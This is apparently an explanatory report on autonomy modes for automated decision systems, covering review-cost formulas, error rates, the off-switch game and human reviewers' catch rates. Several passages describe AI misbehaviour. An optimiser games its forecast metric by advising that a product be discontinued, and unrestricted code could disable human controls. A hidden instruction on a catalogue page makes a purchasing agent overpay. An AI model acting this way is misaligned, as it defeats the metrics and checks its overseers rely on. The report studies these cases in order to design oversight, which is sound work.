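# Graded autonomy modes for automated decision systems: choosing a mode, checking actions and measuring errors

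## The modes, the checks and the kinds of error

An automated decision system is software that selects actions in place of a person or helps a person select them. Shops use these systems to set prices, and banks use them to screen payments. Many are automated optimisers, which search for the actions that score best on a stated objective, such as cost, sales or completed tasks. Any organisation that installs an automated decision system must decide which steps the software may take without a person, and this setting is the system's autonomy mode. The four modes, from least to most independent, are observation, recommendation, approval and supervised execution.

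### One price optimiser in four modes

In an invented example, a pricing manager sets the prices at an online shop that sells household appliances. The shop buys an optimiser whose objective is weekly profit. Every night the optimiser reads the stock levels, rivals' prices and past sales, and one night it calculates a new price for a dehumidifier, £139 instead of £149.

In observation mode, also called shadow running, the system only logs the optimiser's price of £139. The manager doesn't see it, and she proposes, decides and acts as she did before. The optimiser changes nothing, so none of its actions need undoing. The shop can then compare the optimiser's price with the manager's for the same product on the same night. The £139 has to stay hidden because seeing it could influence the manager's price, which would then no longer be an independent comparison.

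In recommendation mode, the optimiser shows the £139 on her screen and she decides whether to use it. She types the price into the shop's system herself, so the software needs no power to alter the price list. If she prefers £145, she enters that instead, and she can change it back tomorrow. But Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a framework for deploying AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools), warn that recommendations can have serious effects even when the system executes nothing.

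In approval mode, the manager no longer has to type in the new price. The optimiser proposes £139 and prepares the change, and the software writes the new price only after she presses a button to approve it. She can reverse the change later. Unlike in recommendation mode, the software holds the credentials to change prices, so the shop needs a mechanism to guarantee that no change goes out without her consent. Her consent must also apply to one particular action. In the fictional banking assistant that Cuneo and colleagues use as their example, a client's approval covers the exact payee, amount, currency and date, and a change to any of these requires a new approval. By the same logic, the manager's approval of £139 does not cover £129.

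In supervised execution the optimiser proposes, decides and acts. It lowers the price at two in the morning, and the manager sees the change on a dashboard at nine. She can still monitor the system, stop it, audit its log and quickly restore the old price, but this doesn't reverse the sales to the forty customers who bought dehumidifiers overnight at £139. "Undo" in this mode often means only stopping further damage.

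### From ten levels to five roles

Engineers were grading automation long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that a person steers from a distance. Divers were reaching their depth limits and nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot, so engineers had to divide the work between an operator and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels for this division. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, which is approval mode as defined above. At level 6 the computer allows the person time to stop the action before it happens. From level 7 upwards the computer does the job alone, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person afterwards.

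The scale became very influential, and Sheridan later remarked with some concern that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. One problem with a single scale is that it assigns one level to a whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each.

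In the shop, the optimiser performs the first two functions, collecting rivals' prices and forecasting demand, in the same way in all four modes, though the names of the modes hide this. The modes differ only in who chooses the price and who puts it into effect. A manager in approval mode who has stopped looking at rivals' prices herself is therefore approving a price based on fully automated data collection and forecasting, and her approval does little to reveal errors in the data. Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design primarily by its effect on human performance, and secondarily by its reliability and the consequences of errors, because automation changes what people do and can impose new coordination demands on them.

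More recent schemes base their levels on the person. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They keep the model, tools, computer and request (to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and vary only the role, to show that the levels do not depend on the technology.

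As an operator, the user plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and findings and can pause it, but may not be able to take direct control. At the two highest levels, as summarised in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), the agent contacts an approver only when it needs approval in specified risk scenarios, and an observer can only monitor.

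Two of these names are easy to confuse with the modes in this report. Feng and colleagues' approver handles the exceptions, whereas approval mode here requires consent to every action it covers. Their observer is a person watching a system that acts, which is close to supervised execution, but in observation mode the system does not act at all.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) comes closer to the four modes, with five levels for software that trades securities. At A0 the agent only observes. At A1 it analyses and recommends, at A2 it acts after a human approves, and at A3 it acts by itself within limits on what it may trade, where and for how much. A4 adds the right to delegate some of that authority to other agents. A0 differs from observation mode because it excludes analysis, while a price optimiser in observation mode analyses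 everything and only logs the answer. Shajari tested the underlying authorisation method on a prototype with a simulated broker, so the levels are a proposed design and are not based on experience with live trading. Cuneo and colleagues arrived at much the same order (assist, recommend, act with approval, bounded autonomy, and then broader supervised autonomy), which suggests that designers now largely agree on the levels.

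### Why a mode is a permission

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from ability, which readers of any of these scales could confuse. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and treat it as a choice the developer makes. A highly capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

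Human organisations already separate ability from permission, so a new employee who is able to sign a contract may still need a manager's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on this comparison at the oil company ExxonMobil. The paper rates each system on what it can do (C1 to C5) and on what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5), and describes two deployed systems whose permission level the company keeps one step below their capability level.

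The more capable of the two systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can break a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and carry them out. The company runs it at A3, where a person supervises and approves the consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could run multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company allows it only to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down a well. The cases show how a company decides how much autonomy to allow, but Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either system, so we can't tell how much harm the lower setting prevented.

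The ability a system needs depends on the task it is permitted to do, so a general capability rating is a poor basis for limiting its autonomy. Zheng and colleagues set such limits in a table that assigns a highest allowed level of autonomy to every level of capability. Feng and colleagues hold that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks. For example, a shop could sensibly let a ten-line script run all night if it matches the cheapest rival's price but never goes below cost plus five per cent, even though the script has almost no ability to reason or plan. Zheng and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope.

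Testing the model therefore cannot determine which autonomy mode to choose. Cuneo and colleagues point out that the same language model can power a read-only assistant or an agent with authority to change operational records. The model's benchmark scores would be the same in both deployments.

A mode is a permission, so it can also differ between actions within a single system. In one of Shajari's examples, the trading agent places orders of up to $20,000 without asking but must ask a human before placing larger ones. Some commercial products make similar distinctions. Among the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), four web-browsing agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments, and three coding agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands.

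*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) puts the idea into a formula. An action *a* lies inside the system's "delegation envelope" *D* only if it passes four tests together:

*D* = { *a* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

The sign ∧ means "and". The four letters stand for semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional conditions, which are roughly whether the action fits the request, whether the evidence supports it, whether it follows the procedure and whether the institution allows it. The system may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. Software often has to estimate whether a condition holds, so a second version of the definition uses probabilities and requires more confidence for more severe actions. In the paper's examples, an agent may draft a message without sending it, or place a hold on an air fare without buying the ticket.

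The shop could do the same. It might let the optimiser change existing prices by up to three per cent under supervised execution, require approval for larger changes, accept only recommendations for new products, and keep the optimiser's ideas for discontinuing products in observation. The best mode for each kind of action depends mostly on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could reverse it.

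### Three kinds of check

Choosing a mode settles when a person comes in. It does not settle what examines the optimiser's proposals, and there are three candidates.

A hard rule is a fixed limit that a machine enforces. It gives the same result for the same input, whatever justification the system produces. The shop might forbid any price below purchase cost and any price change of more than ten per cent in a day. The second rule would block an eleven per cent cut even if there were an excellent reason for it.

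A model reviewer is a separate AI model that judges each proposed action in context, then allows or blocks it. Suppose a storm is coming and the optimiser proposes raising the price of portable generators by nine per cent. The hard rule allows this. A model reviewer with access to the weather forecast might block the increase as profiteering, or might wrongly allow it.

A human reviewer makes the same kind of judgement as a model reviewer. The human reviews an action before it happens in recommendation and approval modes, and usually afterwards in supervised execution. Hard rules and model reviewers can check actions in any mode, including before a person makes the final decision.

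Checks that work by detection can miss things, so Cuneo and colleagues say an organisation should, where feasible, also enforce its most important prohibitions by means that do not rely on the agent's own interpretation. In the shop, that means the price database itself should reject a price below cost.

Every check also needs a standard. Part of that standard is the authorisation scope, the set of targets and actions that the user or organisation has permitted. If the shop has authorised its optimiser to change only product prices, a change to the delivery fee is unauthorised even if it would raise profit.

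### Counting the errors

A check can fail in two ways. The miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that it lets through. The catch rate is the share of those actions that it stops, so the two add up to 100%. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. The miss rate and the false-block rate have different denominators, which matters a good deal when harmful actions are rare.

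Suppose the optimiser proposes 1,000 price changes, of which 10 are harmful, and the shop tries three imaginary checks on the same 1,000.

| Check | Harmful: stopped / let through | Acceptable: stopped / let through | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets everything through | 0 / 10 | 0 / 990 | 99.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Selective | 9 / 1 | 50 / 940 | 94.9% | 10% | 5.1% |
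| Stops everything | 10 / 0 | 990 / 0 | 1.0% | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy here is the share of all 1,000 verdicts that are correct. The check in the top row approves every action and is still 99% accurate, because 990 of the actions were fine. The selective check catches nine of the ten harmful changes, but its accuracy is four percentage points lower.

The arithmetic behind this is short. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

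accuracy = *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

When *h* is 0.01, raising the miss rate from 0 to 100% lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, while raising the false-block rate by the same amount lowers it by 99. Cuneo and colleagues also warn that an aggregate accuracy score can obscure a small but unacceptable set of errors. An accuracy figure alone therefore gives a buyer almost no information about a check on rare harms.

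The same table shows that the selective check stops 59 changes, 50 of which are harmless, so a manager who reviews the stopped changes will find that about five in six did not need stopping. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, the check would stop more than 50 harmless actions for every harmful one.

The measures in the table also apply to human reviewers. A manager in approval mode who approves every proposal without reading it scores the same as the top row: 99% accuracy, no false blocks and no catches.

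Accuracy also counts every error as one mistake in a thousand, however much it costs. One of the ten harmful changes might be a misplaced decimal point that offers 400 dehumidifiers at £13.90 each, about £50,000 less in total than the shop meant to charge. A wrongly blocked price cut might lose the shop a few sales before the manager releases the change.

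## Choosing a mode for each kind of action

Approval mode differs from supervised execution in requiring a review before every action. The review is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs. The loss prevented and the cost of the review both differ greatly between, say, a two per cent price change and a payment to a new supplier.

### What a review is worth

A proposed action has probability *p* of being harmful and causes a loss *L* if it is. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. A reviewer with catch rate *d* misses a share 1 − *d* of harmful actions, so review reduces this expected loss to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review also adds a loss *c* from staff time and delay. If it blocks acceptable actions at a false-block rate *f*, and each false block loses a value of *B*, it adds a further expected loss of (1 − *p*)*fB*.

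The review pays for itself when the total with it is smaller than the loss without it:

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*c* < *p*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*

The right-hand side is the most that an organisation should pay to have one action reviewed.

Suppose a company uses software to pay its suppliers. In one quarter the software proposes 10,000 payments, and 50 of them are duplicates or frauds that would cost $2,000 each. So *p* is 0.005, and without any review the company loses $100,000. Ignoring false blocks, a hasty review that catches 14% of the bad payments stops seven of them and saves $14,000, so it is worth at most $1.40 per payment. A careful review that catches 90% stops 45 and saves $90,000, or $9 per payment. If a reviewer's time costs $30 an hour, the hasty review has to take less than 2.8 minutes per payment to be worthwhile, and the careful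 one less than 18. These limits are proportional to the catch rate, so the company needs to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

The value of a review can vary widely around the average. Suppose 800 of the payments go to new suppliers, and these include 40 of the 50 harmful ones. In this group 5% of payments are harmful, so a careful review is worth $90 per payment. Only ten of the other 9,200 payments are harmful, so the same review is worth about $1.96 per payment. If each review costs $5, reviewing only the payments to new suppliers costs $4,000 and saves $72,000, a net gain of $68,000. Reviewing everything costs $50,000 and saves $90,000, a net gain of $40,000. The net gain is smaller because reviewing the other 9,200 payments costs $46,000 and saves only $18,000, by catching nine harmful payments.

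False blocks can make a poor review worse than none. If the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of good payments, and each one costs $30 in late fees and apologies, the average value of reviewing a payment falls by about $1.49. The careful review is still worth about $7.50, but the hasty one now loses money, so the company should decline it even if it is free.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a closely related rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. A person should review a figure if its chance of being right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that it is still wrong after the review, *c* is the cost of the review and *L* is the cost of a mistake. If a review costs $5 and leaves one figure in a thousand wrong, the cut-off is 99.65% when a mistake costs $2,000 and 89.9% when it costs $50. A figure that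 the software is 95% sure of therefore needs a review if a mistake costs $2,000 but not if it costs $50, so using a single confidence threshold for every field is generally a mistake. The paper also warns that a probability must refer to the thing the organisation is deciding about. For example, reliable confidence scores for separate pieces of text do not combine into a reliable score for the whole document.

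### Reversibility, reach, speed and volume

Reversibility matters mainly because it reduces *L*. If staff can cancel a wrong payment before Friday for $50 of clerical work, the loss is $50 instead of $2,000, and the careful review is worth 23 cents instead of $9. These lower figures apply only if someone notices the error in time to cancel the payment.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that who authorises an action does not affect whether it can be reversed. A manager's approval may prevent a bad payment, but it can't recover the money once it is paid. They distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. In their example, a caseworker can amend an agent's pending note before submission, but undoing a completed filing takes a formal cancellation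 or an appeal. A designer can therefore sometimes change the action instead of the mode, since software that only prepares drafts can safely run with less supervision than software that files them. More generally, Safin and Balta argue that the less opportunity people have to correct an agent, the narrower its powers should be. They consider an agent that reads new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard a reasonable candidate for running almost unattended, since it can't alter any official record.

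Reach also affects *L*, and organisations have a reason to underestimate it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a manufacturer's hypothetical purchasing agent. Its orders affect the seller, the seller's rivals and, if the goods matter for safety, the workers who use them. None of these people agreed to let software place the orders. A manufacturer that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low and review too few orders.

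The same example shows why speed and volume matter. The agent may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees without asking. It reads a seller's catalogue page that contains a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that a clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, whereas an agent keeps making them until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. For an automated system, *L* should therefore include the repeats. The overcharge is at most about 8,300 rupees an order, but about 333,000 rupees over the forty orders. If the agent placed two orders a day, a daily review would have limited the damage to two orders. But high volume also makes frequent review harder, because every extra action adds another *c* and reviewers have limited time.

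Darapaneni and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula for the average cost per action when a share *a* of actions goes unreviewed:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, *c* is the cost of a review, and *β* is how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, *β* is zero, and the best policy is to review every action when *h* is greater than *c* and none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can have the lowest total cost. At *β* = 1.5, the paper's low-stakes agent should act without review 78% of the time. That share drops to 8% when *h* is 80% of *c*, and to zero when *h* exceeds *c*.

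These percentages are not a sound basis for a budget, because Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated *h* or *β* for a real deployment. Their formula also counts no harm after a review, which assumes that the reviewer catches every error. For the hasty reviewer in the invoice example, it would recommend far more reviewing than the company should pay for. Darapaneni and colleagues, too, assign a separate level of autonomy to each class of action, and they add legal limits. European data protection law, for example, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person, however little harm the errors might do.

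Designers rarely calculate any of this and instead follow a verbal rule. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that browses the web, handles files and writes code. Its instructions require a person's approval for any action that is irreversible, potentially harmful or impactful, and tell the agent to ask when in doubt. Sending an email, submitting a form and buying something need approval, while an ordinary web search does not. The rule is a sensible approximation for *L*, but it leaves out the burden of asking and the quality of the answer. These omissions matter little for an agent that buys one train ticket a week, but if software makes 10,000 payments that are all hard to reverse, the rule would send every one to a person.

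The cost formula determines the choice between approval and supervised execution, but the choice of the two lower modes depends on other factors. Recommendation mode suits decisions where the person knows things the software doesn't and would often choose a different action instead of just approving or rejecting the proposed one, as with the shop's new products. Observation mode is for actions where nobody can yet estimate *p*, and its records supply part of the evidence for moving to a higher mode.

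### Doing nothing, asking or acting

A system that can estimate how likely it is to be right can decide case by case whether to ask, instead of following a mode fixed in advance for each kind of action. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out this principle in the 1990s with LookOut, an addition to the Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

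Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and has the system choose the option with the highest expected utility. Some invented numbers show how this works. Acting scores 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if she doesn't. Doing nothing scores 1 if she doesn't want it and 0.4 if she does, because she then has to open the calendar herself. Asking scores 0.8 either way, since it always takes a moment of her time. If *q* is the probability that she wants the appointment, the expected utilities are:

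- doing nothing: 1 − 0.6*q*
- asking: 0.8
- acting: *q*

The system should do nothing when *q* is below one third, ask when *q* is between one third and 0.8, and act when *q* is above 0.8.

The thresholds depend on the stakes and on the user's situation. If an unwanted action did ten times as much damage, so that it scored −9 instead of 0, the system would have to be 98% sure before acting without asking. If the user is concentrating hard and a question disrupts her more, so that asking scores only 0.7, the range in which the system should ask shrinks to between 50% and 70%. If asking scores below 0.625, the system should never ask. Horvitz noted that a user in a hurry suffers more when the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. LookOut let users set the utilities or choose the two thresholds directly.

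*CATWAY* (2026) applies this scheme to robots that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. It sets the thresholds according to how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the robot asks when options tie.

Horvitz's utility for asking combines everything that can happen afterwards, so it doesn't show the chance of a bad answer separately. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models that chance explicitly. A robot has failed at a task and can either carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a person one question. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If its diagnoses are right 80% of the time, the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even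 accuracy is 59%. This falls to 24% if the penalty for asking a question doubles from 3 units to 6, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

Whether a robot should ask depends on its own accuracy. A robot that is usually wrong should still ask, even if a much better diagnostic program exists.

The timing of checks matters in long tasks, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each of 30 steps has a 97% chance of being right, the whole task succeeds only about 40% of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for when a check saves the most time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and seven of them disliked waiting until the end to confirm the result. On finding an error, people typically traced it back through the steps, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. Zhou and colleagues modelled how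 long each stage takes and used the model to place checks at intervals. In a second study with 48 participants, tasks took 13.54% less time with these checks than with a single confirmation at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

The model minimises time, so it suits tasks where a mistake only means redoing work. A purchase in the middle of a task needs its own approval, regardless of when checks are scheduled.

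### Deferring to a judge who can be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses the value of asking mathematically and uses it to work out when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch enabled. The robot can take an action that is worth some amount *U* to a human, but it is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once, which is worth the average value E[*U*]; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch.

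A perfect judge allows the action whenever *U* is positive and stops it whenever *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average after replacing every loss with zero. Without the judge, the robot has to make one choice for all the possibilities, which is worth at most max(E[*U*], 0). The first quantity is never less than the second, and it is strictly greater whenever the robot thinks that both a gain and a loss are possible. So a robot that cares about the human's interests and is unsure of them does best by deferring, even if it is fairly confident.

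Suppose the action has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 500. Acting at once is worth 90 − 50 = 40. With a perfect judge the losses disappear and deferring is worth 90, an advantage of 50. Imperfect judges do less well:

| Judge | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Value of deferring | Advantage over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90 | +50 |
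| Careful | 90% | 5% | 80.5 | +40.5 |
| Hasty | 14% | 5% | 42.5 | +2.5 |
| Hasty and fussy | 14% | 10% | 38 | −2 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 20 | −20 |

The last column is the right-hand side of the cost formula, *p*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*, with *p* = 0.1, *L* = 500 and *B* = 100. The two calculations agree whenever acting at once would be better than doing nothing. The coin-tosser stops half of all harmful actions, a much larger share than the hasty judge does, but is still the worst of the five because its verdicts are unrelated to whether the action is good.

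Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve, they derive the advantage of deferring as

Δ = *σ*²·E[*π*′] − |*μ*|·Pr(*C*)

In the first term, *σ*² measures the robot's uncertainty, and E[*π*′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the real value of the action. In the second, |*μ*| is the size of the robot's best estimate of that value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot. The robot gains from deferring when it is uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. As the robot's uncertainty shrinks, deferring to a human who makes mistakes starts to do more harm than good.

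The result depends on the optimistic assumption that the human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. A manager who approves prices without reading them will pass a misplaced decimal point as readily as a difference of a few pence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions about bell curves and human noise typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. The original game also doesn't count the human's attention, so a real deployment has to subtract *c* for it.

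Deliberately making a system unsure of itself doesn't solve the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the facts, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one achieves little.

### The case for a permanent ceiling

If the choice of mode depends only on the cost comparison, a sufficiently accurate system should act without asking anybody. Some writers disagree and want a limit on autonomy that stays in place however well the system performs. They doubt that anyone can know a powerful system's objective is right, so they don't trust the comparison's estimates of *p* and *L*.

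Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed such a limit in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. The institute hoped to give such an AI a safe objective. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the objective, the chance of disaster on switching on the AI would exceed 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

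Karnofsky suggested building tools instead of agents, which would make recommendation mode the normal way to run even the most capable systems. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure. An agent then executes that action, while a tool reports it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Because a tool has no goal that depends on the user's response, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He believed that nearly all existing software could run as tools, and that very advanced AI could too.

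His limit on autonomy was somewhat flexible. Critics had objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could request the data it needed, and that people could drop particular steps of review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that advice also affects what happens in the world. A program that gives advice has to choose from a vast number of possible messages, and whatever measure it uses to choose becomes an objective. If a shop scores its optimiser on the accuracy of its sales forecasts, the optimiser could forecast zero sales of the dehumidifier and advise the manager to stop selling it. If she follows the advice, the forecast will be perfect. Yudkowsky added that people often can't check the advice they get. If a system recommends a DNA sequence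 as a cure for cancer, no one can tell by looking at it whether the protein will fold as promised, so the person who carries out the plan has to trust the system.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen agrees that the line between advice and action is blurred. He returns to Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which controls no traffic lights but changes the traffic because so many drivers follow its directions. He also argues that people check advice less the more they trust it. His main argument is about competition. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading decision takes, faster software can at most double the speed of the whole process. A rival without the person has no such limit. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first added a great deal, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a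 misplaced click. Systems that act can also learn faster, because they can choose what to try next, while a purely advisory system has to learn from whatever data it receives.

Gwern's commercial prediction has held up well. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent products and found that most carried out whole tasks by themselves and rarely asked for confirmation. But the products people buy aren't necessarily safe, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the change. Competitive pressure is also stronger for some actions than for others. Half a second of human delay ruins a high-speed trading strategy, but twenty minutes makes no difference to an invoice due in a month.

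Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were arguing about machines far more capable than any that existed in 2012, but both points also apply to ordinary software. Recommendation mode prevents the software from acting directly, so it can't place forty bad orders before anyone looks. It gives much less protection against bad advice that the person can't check, because *d* is then close to zero whether the person or the software carries out the action.

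Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, set the limit on autonomy much higher than Karnofsky did. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes five levels of control. At the lowest, a model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the middle levels, the model chooses among functions that people have written and may decide how often to repeat them. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues oppose only this top level, and would prohibit it even for an AI that matched all human abilities.

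Mitchell and colleagues examined how handing over more control affects fourteen values, including safety, privacy, efficiency and accuracy. They expect the risks to safety, security and privacy to grow, while for some other values, such as efficiency, they expect both benefits and risks to grow. They found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. The analysis draws on earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports to identify what could go wrong, but does not measure how often it does. They also report that supporters of full autonomy hope it could compensate for human error or help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

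Their most vivid evidence is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the mistake. The formula would require a human review here too, since *L* is large enough to outweigh almost any *c*. The incident therefore strongly supports requiring approval before a missile launch, but it doesn't by itself support a limit on every kind of system.

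A better argument for the ceiling is that the cost formula evaluates one action at a time and assumes that someone can still review the next one. Unrestricted code could disable the controls, reducing the catch rate to zero for every later action. Mitchell and colleagues base their case largely on the possibility that a system could override human control in this way. Their ceiling still allows considerable independence. For example, a coding agent can write and run programs all night in a sealed test environment and stay below the ceiling, provided that people set the boundaries and the agent cannot change them.

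## Recommendation and approval: how many errors people catch

Whether a review is worth doing depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate, *d*. When researchers planted errors for reviewers to find, they measured catch rates from about 5% to above 80%. So *d* can be low even in recommendation and approval modes, where nothing happens until a person agrees.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose the pricing manager has sixty proposals to approve one morning, and one of them is the dehumidifier at £13.90. To stop it, she first has to notice that this line deserves a second look. She then needs information that doesn't come from the optimiser, such as the purchase cost, and enough time to use it. Finally, she has to be willing to refuse. If any step fails, the price goes through, so the catch rate is a product:

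*d* = *n* · *i* · *t* · *r*

Here *n* is the probability that the manager notices a harmful price, and *i*, *t* and *r* are the probabilities that she has the information, has the time and refuses, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If every step succeeds 80% of the time, she catches only 41% of harmful prices. To catch 90%, she needs each step to succeed more than 97% of the time. Her catch rate also can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step, so a manager who notices 20% of harmful prices can't catch more than 20%, however much time and authority she has.

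People often miss errors because they stop checking an aid that is usually right. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and participants could check most diagnoses by opening a few instrument readings. When the aid was wrong, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it anyway, depending on the experiment. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. Most of the participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, but a minority had opened them and still accepted it. Manzey and colleagues think some people discount evidence against the aid, while others look at the evidence without taking it in.

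Independent information helps reviewers only if they understand it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand and planted errors. Workers caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% when they had to apply a rule about which emissions count, even though the table and the rules were always on the screen.

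Review time is easy to neglect, even though it is the easiest step to calculate. After the first three tables, the workers took about 48 seconds per table. At that rate, a reviewer with 400 similar checks a day would need five hours and twenty minutes. If her employer allows one hour, she has nine seconds for each check. The workers generally spent no longer on incorrect figures than on correct ones.

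Refusing usually takes more work than agreeing. Half of Beck and colleagues' workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. The extra work made them reject fewer figures, which lowered both their catch rate and their false-block rate, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Attitude to AI mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

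### One dangerous command among many

Software developers who use AI agents face all four problems at once. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes programs and runs commands on the developer's computer. In approval mode it shows a permission prompt before each command that needs consent, and a long session can produce dozens of prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people read these prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were joining a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it never ran anything dangerous.

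Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. This is almost exactly the rate of the hasty reviewer in the invoice example. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model reviewer's rate stayed flat.

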